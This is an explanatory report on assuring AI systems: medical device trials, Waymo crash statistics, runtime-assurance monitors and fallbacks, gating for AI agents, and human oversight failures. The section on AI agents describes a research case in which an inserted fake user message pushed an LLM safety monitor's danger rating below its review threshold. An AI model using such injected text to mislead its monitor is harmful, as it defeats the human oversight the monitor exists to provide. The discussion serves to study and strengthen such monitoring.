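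Few AI devices have gone beyond the early steps. For *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by early December 2025. They could link only 34 of the devices to a registered prospective trial, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *FDA cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*. Researchers had tested just three for their effect on outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

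Abulibdeh and colleagues want the FDA to require evidence in stages. According to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, they propose a minimum of 500 patients before clearance and 2,000, at several centres, afterwards. Studies of this size would reveal common problems but are far too small to detect rare, severe ones. If none of 2,000 patients is seriously injured, the rule of three shows only that the risk is probably below 1 in 667. MASAI needed more than 100,000 women because interval cancers affect fewer than two in 1,000.

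Holding every device to the same requirement would also waste effort. If Great Ormond Street's model misjudges how long a child will stay, the hospital may be short of a bed, so silent running followed by a few weeks of supervised use would be enough. A tool that could contribute to a death needs more testing. If it adds a warning to a process that already works, supervised use at several different sites may be enough, provided somebody measures whether the warnings distract staff from other patients. If it removes a human check, as in MASAI, its developer should normally complete a randomised trial before wide use.

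Taking the steps in order also matters more when the possible harm is severe. A hospital that skips silent running with a bed-planning tool risks some confusion, but with an insulin-dosing tool, a changed file format could cause a fatal dose.

A *stepped-wedge* trial partly answers the industry's objection that trials delay useful tools. Every site eventually gets the system, but in random order, so researchers can compare sites that have it with sites still waiting. Sánchez mentions such a trial of stroke software at four American centres, in which treatment to remove the clot began about 11 minutes sooner with the software. A hospital group that already plans to introduce a tool gradually can get this kind of evidence at little extra cost by choosing the order at random.

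### Driverless cars against human drivers

Serious crashes are too rare for a randomised trial of driverless cars to be practical, so researchers compare the cars' crash rates with those of human drivers. Waymo publishes the largest comparison. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. They had about 180 crashes in which someone was injured, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 expected for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. They had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 expected for human drivers.

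These percentages depend heavily on the human benchmark, which Waymo's researchers built in several steps:

- They took police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates, and kept only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets. The result therefore does not cover freeways.
- They gave more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most, because crash rates are usually higher in dense parts of a city.
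- They added injury crashes that nobody reported to the police, which the US road safety agency puts at 32% of the total. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.
- They counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's crashed cars with the number of human crashes would make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it is.

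Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them, but only if something touched the Waymo car. If one of its cars made two others swerve into each other, that crash would not count. Police records also leave out cars that cause a crash without contact, so the comparison with human drivers is consistent, but it could miss a difference between driverless cars and human drivers in this kind of harm.

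Waymo's own researchers developed these methods and published them in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data. Waymo also worked with the insurer Swiss Re on a separate comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that in this comparison Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference.

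The most independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read reports of 977 incidents involving automated cars from several companies. Companies have had to report even trivial contact, so the researchers judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to the end of 2024, which was 68% below the rate for human drivers. The rate of crashes with injuries was 81% below that for human drivers.

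The two methods are so different that their close agreement on injuries (81% and 82%) makes it unlikely that Waymo's advantage comes mainly from one doubtful assumption. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Teoh and colleagues used a wider urban area, did not weight it by where Waymo drives, and did not add unreported crashes. They also left out many minor Waymo crashes, which lowered Waymo's crash rate in their comparison.

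Both comparisons still have weaknesses. Teoh and colleagues had to take the mileage from Waymo, since US law does not require companies to publish it. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes studied were empty, so fewer people could be injured. Because the benchmark is the average human driver, the results do not show how Waymo compares with the "careful and competent" driver in British law. Waymo says it cannot easily make that comparison because nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover.

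### What the mileage says about deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because its cars have driven too few miles for a statistically meaningful comparison. Its total is close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths. Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo.

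In the areas Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would be involved in about six over Waymo's 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars had been in two, that would look like a two-thirds reduction, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. The 50 million miles in the IIHS study are even less informative, because Waymo had no fatal crashes over that distance and human drivers would have had only about one.

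The fall in serious injuries is better evidence. Fatal crashes have much in common with crashes that cause serious injuries, so a 95% reduction in serious crashes makes it likely that deaths have fallen too, though it does not establish by how much. A fleet could also have a rare fault, such as misreading one type of level crossing, that seldom causes minor injuries but kills several people when it occurs.

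Waymo gathered this evidence by expanding in stages. Its cars drove about 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024. It began driverless operation in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023, again on a small scale. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that an early comparison, over the first 7.1 million miles, had already found 80% fewer injury crashes. Data from later miles has made the estimate more precise and shown that the benefit lasted as the service grew.

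Staged expansion can reveal faults while a fleet is still small, as it did at Cruise, General Motors' driverless car company. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually the safe response to a crash, and Cruise's developers had not prepared the car for an exception. Cruise stopped driverless operation that month, when it had a few hundred cars. The same fault in a national fleet could have hurt more people before anyone found it.

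### Why a result may not transfer

A model can be equally accurate in two places but useful in only one. Suppose a test detects 90% of people with a disease and correctly clears 90% of those without it. In a specialist hospital where 200 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, the test flags 180 of them and 80 healthy people, so 69% of its alarms are correct. In a village clinic where only 10 of every 1,000 patients have it, the test flags 9 of them and 99 healthy people, so only 8% of its alarms are correct. Staff who see eleven false alarms for every real one may soon ignore them all.

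The model's performance often changes as well. The new site may store images differently, as in Toronto, or have brighter rooms, as in Thailand. Its doctors may order tests at different times, which affects a model that uses those orders as inputs. A supplier's update can have a similar effect at a single site. MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that in Norwegian data the newer version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. That is probably an improvement, but it changes which women would get a second reader, and the trial did not test that change.

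The standard practice against which software is tested can also differ between countries. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reader for the software to replace. The MASAI trial supports replacing most second readings. An American hospital that used it to justify having no radiologist read the mammograms would be going far beyond the evidence.

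Waymo's results by city show the same effect. Its reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, but its own crash rate is only slightly lower in San Francisco (0.67 per million miles, against 0.86 in Los Angeles). Most of the difference comes from the human benchmark, which is nearly three times as high in San Francisco. Using a different benchmark, Teoh and colleagues found the smallest clear advantage in San Francisco, 35%, compared with 76% in Phoenix. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than human drivers', but this was based on only two crashes. These figures don't predict how the cars would perform in a city with heavy snow, because neither Waymo's data nor its benchmark includes such a city.

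*Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) describes the lack of local evidence as a major gap in medical AI, and silent running is the natural way to fill it. The number of patients needed depends on how common the disease is. A hospital needs roughly 100 patients with the disease to distinguish a tool that detects 80% of cases from one that detects 90%. If one patient in 10 has the disease, that means running the tool on 1,000 patients, which a busy department might see in a few weeks. If one in 1,000 has it, the hospital needs 100,000. Small hospitals would have to pool their results with others that have similar patients and equipment, or rely on the supplier's evidence and monitor the tool closely once it is in use.

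## Real-time monitoring, fallback and shutdown

A model that has done well in tests and trials will still make mistakes in use, including some its developers have never seen. Engineers therefore often add a second, much simpler system that monitors the model while it runs and takes over if something goes wrong. They call this *runtime assurance*. Developers then have to show that the simpler system will catch a dangerous mistake in time, rather than that a neural network will never make one.

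### How runtime assurance works

*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces the idea to the *Simplex architecture*, which Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998. An advanced controller normally runs the machine, while a simpler, thoroughly checked controller stands by. A monitor selects which one is in control.

The standards body ASTM published a version for uncrewed aircraft in 2017 and revised it in *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The standard's main example is a system that stops an aircraft from flying into the ground, like the one on the US Air Force's F-16 fighters. The advanced controller in this example is the pilot, whom ASTM counts as unassured because even a licensed pilot can black out or become disoriented.

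| Part | What it does | In the ground-collision system |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Normally controls the aircraft, without assurance to aviation standards | The pilot |
| Input manager | Rejects impossible or inconsistent data | Checks readings such as height and speed |
| Safety monitor | Compares the aircraft's behaviour with safety limits | Predicts whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground |
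| Recovery function | Provides a trusted backup | An autopilot that pulls the aircraft away from the ground |
| Switch | Passes on commands from exactly one source | Gives control to the autopilot, then back to the pilot |

The switching rule depends on what the backup can do. *Certified Control* (2021) explains that engineers first work out the *recovery region*, the set of situations from which the backup can always return the machine to safety. The monitor must switch to the backup before the machine leaves that region. ASTM's version therefore has an outer limit that the aircraft must never cross and an inner threshold that triggers the backup. The backup may bring the aircraft back inside the threshold so that the advanced controller can resume, or it may have to stay in control. If the aircraft crosses the outer limit, the protection has failed. Designers should also prevent rapid switching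 between the two controllers, for instance by requiring extra margin before the advanced controller resumes.

This protection exists only where the monitor can detect a problem and the backup can deal with it. Suppose a drone's monitor works in winds of up to 60 kilometres an hour, but its backup autopilot can hold the drone steady only up to 40. ASTM then does not allow the system to be used in winds above 40. The developer can build a better backup or keep the drone on the ground when the wind is stronger than that.

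The monitor, switch and backup need the assurance level that the function itself would have needed. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that if a wrong command could be catastrophic, all three must be at DAL A, while the advanced controller may have no assurance level. This can be a good trade-off because checking a small program to DAL A is feasible, and nobody yet knows how to do it for a large neural network. Developers can also retrain the network after certification without reopening most of the approval. However, ASTM warns designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed advanced controller.

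Engineers disagree about how to establish that the backup is safe. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), one school verifies the backup thoroughly in advance, while another assumes nothing about it and checks its plans during operation. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) take the second approach in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. Before their system accepts a command, it checks that the backup has a safe plan for the situation the command would lead to. If it doesn't, the system follows the last plan that passed the check. They proved that this prevented collisions in simulated groups of F-16s, even though the neural networks in control sometimes gave unsafe commands. The proof depends on the accuracy of the equations that describe how the aircraft move, but the method lets developers use effective backups that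 are too complicated to verify in advance.

### What a monitor can check

The simplest monitors check whether the system is still inside its operational design domain (ODD). A drone can compare wind speed and its altitude with declared limits. For images, software can estimate how much a new picture differs from the training pictures. This helps detect snow or a dirty lens, but a picture of a man in a dark coat at dusk may differ little from the training pictures, and the model may still miss him.

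Checks on the output often give stronger protection, because they work whatever caused the model's mistake. An insulin pump can refuse any dose above a maximum. In ALAADy, a German cargo drone project that Nagarajan and colleagues describe, the monitor checks whether the aircraft has left its permitted area. Such limits cannot catch a wrong answer that looks reasonable, such as a runway marked 30 metres left of the real one.

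Many models also produce a confidence score, and a monitor can trigger the backup when the score is low, with almost no extra computation. But neural networks often produce high scores for inputs unlike anything in their training data, which is when a warning would be most useful.

The monitor can also compare the model's answer with one from a second method. Since learned components tend to share faults, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) favours combining different algorithms or sensors. Its design applies the Simplex idea to perception instead of steering, which is a harder problem. A ground-collision monitor knows the aircraft's height from instruments and the terrain from a map, but a monitor for a pedestrian detector needs its own way of noticing pedestrians. It can at least have an easier task than the detector. A laser scanner that finds something solid in the road doesn't have to work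 out what it is before the car brakes. (The lookup-table safety net for collision avoidance avoids this difficulty, because its developers can list every error in advance.)

Designers can combine several monitors, with a rule for choosing between their recommendations. Adding monitors catches more errors but also produces more false alarms. If four monitors each raise one false alarm in 100 hours, the system will have about one every 25 hours.

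### How much a monitor reduces the risk

The basic calculation is a multiplication:

hazard rate = the AI's error rate × share of errors the monitor misses

Suppose a neural network flying a cargo drone gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 flight hours, and a monitor misses one such command in 100. The monitor cuts the hazard rate a hundredfold, to 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000 flight hours. The drone then meets aviation's target for a major failure, which is stricter than the target for a minor failure that it met without the monitor.

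To meet the target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, the monitor could miss only one dangerous command in a million. By the rule of three, testers would have to see it catch three million dangerous commands in a row to confirm that rate. Confirming the more modest rate of one in 100 takes only about 300 catches in a row. Testers can feed faulty commands to the monitor in a simulator instead of waiting 300,000 hours for the network to make 300 mistakes, but they can only use faults they have thought of.

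The multiplication also assumes that the monitor is no more likely to fail when the network does. Suppose 5% of the network's dangerous commands happen because ice has blocked an airspeed sensor, and the monitor relies on the same sensor. It then misses all of those errors and one in 100 of the rest:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 0.06

The hazard rate is six times as high as before. Making the monitor ten times as good at catching the other errors would reduce the share it misses only from about 6% to about 5%. A second airspeed sensor of a different type would help far more.

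Shared causes of failure can be hard to see on a diagram. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other AI systems with bodies, points out that duplicate components may share software, communication links, calibration or a power supply. Programs may also share a computer. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the advanced controller, and its guarantee holds only if the monitor and backup run correctly in every control cycle. If the advanced controller, monitor and backup all run on one processor and it freezes, the drone has no protection.

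False alarms add risk because the fallback can also injure people. If the drone's monitor raises a false alarm once in 100 hours and the drone responds with a careful landing that injures someone once in 10,000 landings, false alarms cause one injury in a million hours. If the drone instead cuts its engine and falls, and one fall in 100 injures someone, false alarms cause one injury in 10,000 hours, which is ten times the rate at which the monitor misses dangerous commands. ASTM recommends setting an acceptable false alarm rate in the specification.

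### Whether there is enough time

A monitor that catches every error is useless if it catches them too late:

detection time + switching time + recovery time < time the hazard needs to develop

Suppose a ventilator's AI controller stops delivering breaths, and the patient can go 60 seconds without air before harm begins. The backup takes 2 seconds to start and another 20 to restore the patient's oxygen. An airflow monitor might detect the missing breaths in 10 seconds, for a total of 32 seconds. A monitor that measures oxygen at the patient's finger might take 40 seconds because its reading lags behind, for a total of 62 seconds, which is too long.

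ASTM requires designers to measure the total time from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. This includes the time to choose and start a backup, which is easy to forget if the backup is already running during tests.

For moving vehicles, engineers usually do this calculation in distance, since braking or pulling up slows the approach to danger. A fighter diving at 45 degrees at 250 metres a second loses about 177 metres of height every second. If the system takes 1.5 seconds to detect the danger and roll the aircraft upright, the aircraft loses 265 metres in that time, then about another 450 during a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. The system must therefore act at least 715 metres above the ground. In a 10-degree dive at the same speed, it needs only about 90 metres.

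The monitor has to recalculate its height threshold continuously and act at almost the last moment, because no single height would work for both dives. With a 90-metre threshold, the steep dive would end in a crash, and a 715-metre threshold would constantly interrupt pilots who were flying low on purpose.

### A success in fighter aircraft

One design requirement for the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), according to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, was that it should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. Pilots would probably have switched off a system that took control during ordinary low flying.

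The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is designed to prevent pilots from flying a working aircraft into the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, reports that these crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths and 26% of aircraft losses. They happen when pilots concentrate too hard on a target, lose their sense of direction or faint in a tight turn. Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, describes a trainee who lost consciousness under high g-forces and survived because the system flew the aircraft away from the ground.

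The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, a page by the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both counts come from organisations that developed the system, and neither includes false activations or crashes it failed to prevent. They are still unusually direct evidence, because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive would almost certainly have died. The laboratory estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such crashes. The F-35 has had the system since 2019, and the US Navy will begin installing it on two of its own jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

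Auto GCAS would work much the same way if a neural network were flying. But preventing ground collisions suits a monitor unusually well because the ground does not move, engineers know exactly how an F-16 responds to its controls, and pulling up is nearly always right. Few AI systems on the road or in hospitals have all three advantages.

### EASA's two objectives

EASA accepts that developers may be unable to fully explain or assure a trained model, and its 2024 concept paper has two objectives for the risk that remains. Under one of them, SRM-01, an applicant first plans all the other work and then decides whether it covers the explainability and learning assurance objectives well enough. If not, the applicant needs an extra layer of protection. EASA says systems with more authority or a more critical function are more likely to need this layer, and that applicants should also consider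 any in-service experience with the system.

SRM-02 requires the applicant to provide that layer. EASA suggests monitoring the model's output and, if it goes wrong, deactivating the AI system and switching to a traditional backup. Where relevant, the applicant may also let users switch off the AI function so that wrong outputs do not distract them. Switching it off may be enough for a display that highlights runways, but not for a system that is flying the aircraft.

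EASA wants the safety assessment to include the new layer and, if necessary, to set requirements for it. These may include independence from the AI component, but EASA does not demand it in every case. The two objectives also set no maximum miss rate or response time. Because a shared sensor can greatly distort the calculation, applicants should treat independence as the normal requirement for a dangerous function and justify any exception.

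Runtime assurance has a smaller role under EASA than under ASTM. ASTM offers it as an alternative to assuring the advanced function during development, so a drone maker could use a commercial product with no development records. Under EASA's concept paper, runtime assurance can only make up for gaps in explainability and learning assurance, and cannot replace any of the safety, security or ethics assessments. EASA's caution is reasonable for aircraft with passengers, since a monitor with an unknown blind spot would leave the passengers relying on the model alone. ASTM wrote mainly for uncrewed aircraft, where a failure often threatens fewer people.

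### When switching off is dangerous

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* observes that no single response is safe for every machine. Switching off is usually the safest response for a machine tool or a chatbot, but a robot that cuts its power while balancing or carrying a load may fall on someone. Designers therefore have to find a *safe state* for each system and a way to reach it.

| System | If it simply stops | Usual fallback | What the fallback needs |
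|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft in flight | Nobody is controlling it, and it may crash | Another pilot, a simpler autopilot or an automatic landing | Working controls and a runway within reach |
| Car in traffic | It blocks a lane, and another vehicle may hit it | Slow down and pull over | A clear space and correct information about its surroundings |
| Insulin pump | Blood glucose rises, dangerously so after some hours | Pause insulin if glucose is low, or return to a preset rate if the sensor fails | A reliable glucose reading or a suitable preset rate |

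An aircraft has the hardest task because it is safe only once it has landed. *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval* (Ryan, 2026) describes an emergency system that selects an airport, communicates with air traffic control and lands the aircraft when the pilot can no longer fly. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that Garmin's version, despite being installed on that many aircraft, has only one recorded activation in a real emergency, which succeeded. One success in one attempt is statistically compatible with a success rate as low as 5%, so most of the evidence for such a system has to come from test flights and simulation. Any fallback that people rarely need will have similarly little evidence from real use.

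Crashing can be the safe option for an aircraft with nobody on board. If the ALAADy drone leaves its permitted area, the system ends the flight before the drone can reach a town. This works because the designers chose a route over almost empty land, where the only likely losses are the drone and its cargo.

The same insulin pump action can be safe or dangerous, depending on the patient's blood glucose. In a 2013 trial, Richard Bergenstal and colleagues gave 247 people pumps with glucose sensors. About half of the pumps also stopped delivering insulin for up to two hours when glucose fell below a set level. Over three months, the people with these pumps had about a third fewer episodes of low glucose at night, and their average glucose did not rise. The two-hour limit matters because most pump users take no long-acting insulin. If a pump stays off for many hours, they can develop ketoacidosis,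 a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. When the sensor fails, the pump lacks the reading it needs to determine which danger is closer, so it usually returns to a rate that the patient and doctor chose in advance.

A fallback can cause harm even in a car, which can stop within seconds. In the Cruise crash of October 2023, the car dragged a pedestrian as it pulled over, and this fallback made her injuries worse. The software had misclassified the impact as a side collision and failed to keep track of the woman under the car, so the car tried to clear the lane, as it was designed to do after a side collision.

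The fallback relied on the car's picture of its surroundings, which was wrong. This is another example of the shared-cause problem. ASTM's rule that a backup may use only independently checked data is meant to prevent this. Cruise might also have found the danger through analysis, by treating the pull-over as a function with its own hazards and listing what could be under or beside the car.

Cruise could not easily have found the problem by driving. The company later estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles, and its driverless cars had covered only about 5 million. Cruise changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after such a collision. But staying put would be wrong on a level crossing or if the car were on fire, so no fixed rule can replace an accurate check of the surroundings.

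### AI agents and robots

Researchers are now adapting runtime assurance to *AI agents*, which are usually language models that act through other software, such as by changing files or placing orders. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes conditions, called gates, that an agent must meet before each consequential action. One gate checks that the agent's information is current, and another that any required human reviewer is available. If the agent fails a gate or the result is unknown, it cannot act. An agent preparing a prescription from an old medication list would have to fetch a new list and then get a clinician's approval before acting.

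The alternative is to add up warning signs into a risk score and block the action if the score is too high. An action with one serious warning sign can then get through because everything else about it looks fine. Zabolotnii cites a software vendor's introductory example in which a message that is 85% likely to be asking for login details scores only 0.38, below the 0.6 needed to quarantine it.

Zabolotnii compared the score with the gates on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent proposed to change a file. With the example weights, the score allowed 56 of the 63 actions it should have blocked and all 24 that needed human review. With weights and a threshold tuned afterwards, it matched the gates in every case. In general, the two methods agree only if the score blocks an action whenever there is a single warning, which makes it equivalent to a set of gates.

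A harder test used 124 new cases written by a model from another company that had not seen the gates. The gates allowed 35 of the 79 actions they should have stopped, and the tuned score allowed the same number. The system had no detector for those problems, so how it combined its warnings made no difference. A monitor that missed 44% of real errors would cut the hazard rate by only a little more than half. These cases are not a sample of real errors, so the real miss rate could be higher or lower, but they suggest how much a monitor's results can depend on who writes the test cases.

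An attacker can also mislead the monitor of an AI agent, a problem that aircraft engineers rarely face. Zabolotnii describes a research system in which one language model rated the danger of another's actions from 0 to 10, and any action rated 3 or more had to wait for a person. When the researchers inserted a fake message that appeared to come from the user, the average rating of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and in 12 of 30 runs the rating fell below 3. The monitor was also reading the attacker's text, so a single message could mislead both models.

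Fixed rules are harder to bypass through persuasion. A program called Progent checks each action against written permissions without using a language model, much as an infusion pump enforces a maximum dose. But an agent can still take a permitted action for a bad reason, such as ordering an approved drug based on an old record.

Researchers have tested little of this work outside constructed examples. Zabolotnii says the results do not establish safety in real use or effectiveness across different fields. Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, sets out a safe-stop protocol with a separate monitor, a gate that every action must pass and a person who authorises any restart, but reports no working version and no experiments. For robots, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes six levels of trustworthiness, T0 to T5, to describe how well the evidence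 supports a particular use. The levels are a proposal for future standards, and no robot can yet be certified under them. Auto GCAS has been in service for over a decade, and nothing comparable exists for AI agents.

Agents also usually lack a trusted backup. An F-16 has a simple autopilot that can pull up, but no simple program can finish an agent's half-written software, so the fallback is normally to stop or ask a person. Stopping can also do damage. If an agent halts while moving patient records between two databases, some patients may have no record in either. Developers can avoid this by having the agent work on a copy and replacing the original only after the whole job has passed its checks. Working on a copy doesn't help with a payment or a drug order, which may be irreversible, so these have to be checked before the agent sends them.

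## Human intervention

When an AI agent has no trusted backup, its usual fallback is to ask a person. NIST recommends human intervention alongside shutdown. Several regulators assume human intervention when setting requirements, and ask for less assurance if a person makes the final decision. Carmakers can give a fault a lower grade if drivers could control it. The IMDRF puts software in a lower category if it only informs a doctor, and Collins Aerospace's altitude tool is at DAL D because a pilot can reject its advice.

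A person in this role acts as a runtime monitor, so the benefit depends on the share of errors they miss. The lower grades assume that this share is small. Even the middle controllability rating for a car fault requires that at least 90% of people could avoid the harm. In aviation, each step down in severity from catastrophic to minor lets a failure happen 100 times as often. If a failure is rated one step lower because the crew can intervene, they have to prevent the worse outcome about 99 times in 100.

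### Why people make poor monitors

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained why it is hard for people to step in when automation fails. Engineers automate a factory or a cockpit partly because they consider human operators unreliable. They then leave the operators the tasks they could not automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Even highly motivated people lose attention within about half an hour when they watch a display on which almost nothing happens. An alarm can monitor the readings instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators write down readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Automation can also hide a fault. If a pipe leaks, a controller may keep opening a valve to compensate, and every reading looks normal until the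 valve is fully open.

Taking over from an automated system is hard partly because skills fade without use. An expert who has only watched for years may handle the controls like a beginner, in an emergency that demands more skill than usual. The operator also needs to know what has been happening. Bainbridge noted that plant operators who controlled the process by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to act within seconds of an alarm doesn't have time to do this.

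These problems get worse as the automation improves. If a system needs help once in 100 hours, an operator who works 1,600 hours a year gets 16 chances to practise. If it needs help once in 10,000 hours, the operator gets one chance in about six years. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

She also argued that if a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic, and that if nobody can build a reliable automatic response, the plant should not be built unless the consequences of failure are acceptable. Her paper is mostly argument, supported by a handful of early studies, but a fatal crash 35 years later fits her argument closely.

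### The Uber safety driver

The software in Uber's test car failed to predict that Elaine Herzberg would cross its path in Tempe in 2018. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) also examines the driver, who was supposed to make up for such failures. Uber had limited the software's emergency braking to reduce false alarms and relied on the driver to act instead. It had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. In a later recreation of the crash, a standard Volvo either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

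The driver had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. That night her phone streamed a television show for the whole trip, and she spent nearly a third of it looking down towards the phone. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

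The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision and a lack of measures against *automation complacency*, the tendency to pay too little attention to a system because it seldom fails. Uber's test division had no safety department and no formal safety plan. Each car had carried two people until about five months before the crash, when Uber gave both jobs to the driver so it could run more cars. Cameras recorded the drivers, but supervisors rarely looked at the video.

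The driver broke an explicit rule by streaming a show, which is different from drifting off after half an hour of empty road, so the crash may reveal little about people who are trying to do the job. But Uber had already caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy in under a year, from the few videos it did review. A company that relies on a person as its last protection has to plan for how its staff actually behave, and Uber had good evidence that some of its drivers broke the rules.

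When testing resumed, Uber put two people in each car again and left Volvo's emergency braking on. A new camera system alerted the driver and a supervisor whenever the driver looked away for several seconds. Each change made the car less dependent on one person's attention.

### Doctors who follow wrong advice

Doctors reading scans are prone to the automation bias that concerns the FDA, even though they make a decision about every case and so are not bored in the way a safety driver is. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious they look. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a grade for each one. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

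| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group of monitors let through more than half of the wrong suggestions. Monitoring at that level would cut the rate of harmful errors by less than half, whereas a carmaker would need a tenfold cut for the middle controllability rating.

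The exact figures probably don't apply to a hospital. As Sánchez notes, the AI was simulated, it was wrong far more often than real products are, and no patient depended on the answers. Real consequences might make radiologists more careful, but errors are rarer in real use, and people are worse at catching rare errors. The experiment also had no readings without suggestions, so some of the gap may exist because correct suggestions helped.

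*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a study in which nine doctors read 20 brain scans with and without AI, looking for bulges in the arteries. When the AI marked a bulge that wasn't there, inexperienced doctors called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63% without AI. For very experienced doctors, the figure was 63% both with and without AI. So expertise can protect doctors from AI errors, at least false alarms, though this was a very small group.

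Findings that an AI misses may be harder to catch than false ones, because nothing on the screen marks them for a second look. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, but the result suggests a risk when hospitals use software to decide where doctors should look.

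Warning people about these effects may not be enough. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, yet those given deliberately wrong advice from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those given sound advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped a little. Doctors also do about as badly when they think the wrong advice came from a human expert. A second doctor is therefore a weaker check after seeing the first one's opinion.

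### Does working with AI erode skill?

Bainbridge's claim that unused skills fade is harder to test, because researchers have to measure people before they start using a system and again when it is off. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports such a comparison at four Polish centres, which in late 2021 introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The software was on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the roughly three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the roughly three months after.

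The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days when they worked without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

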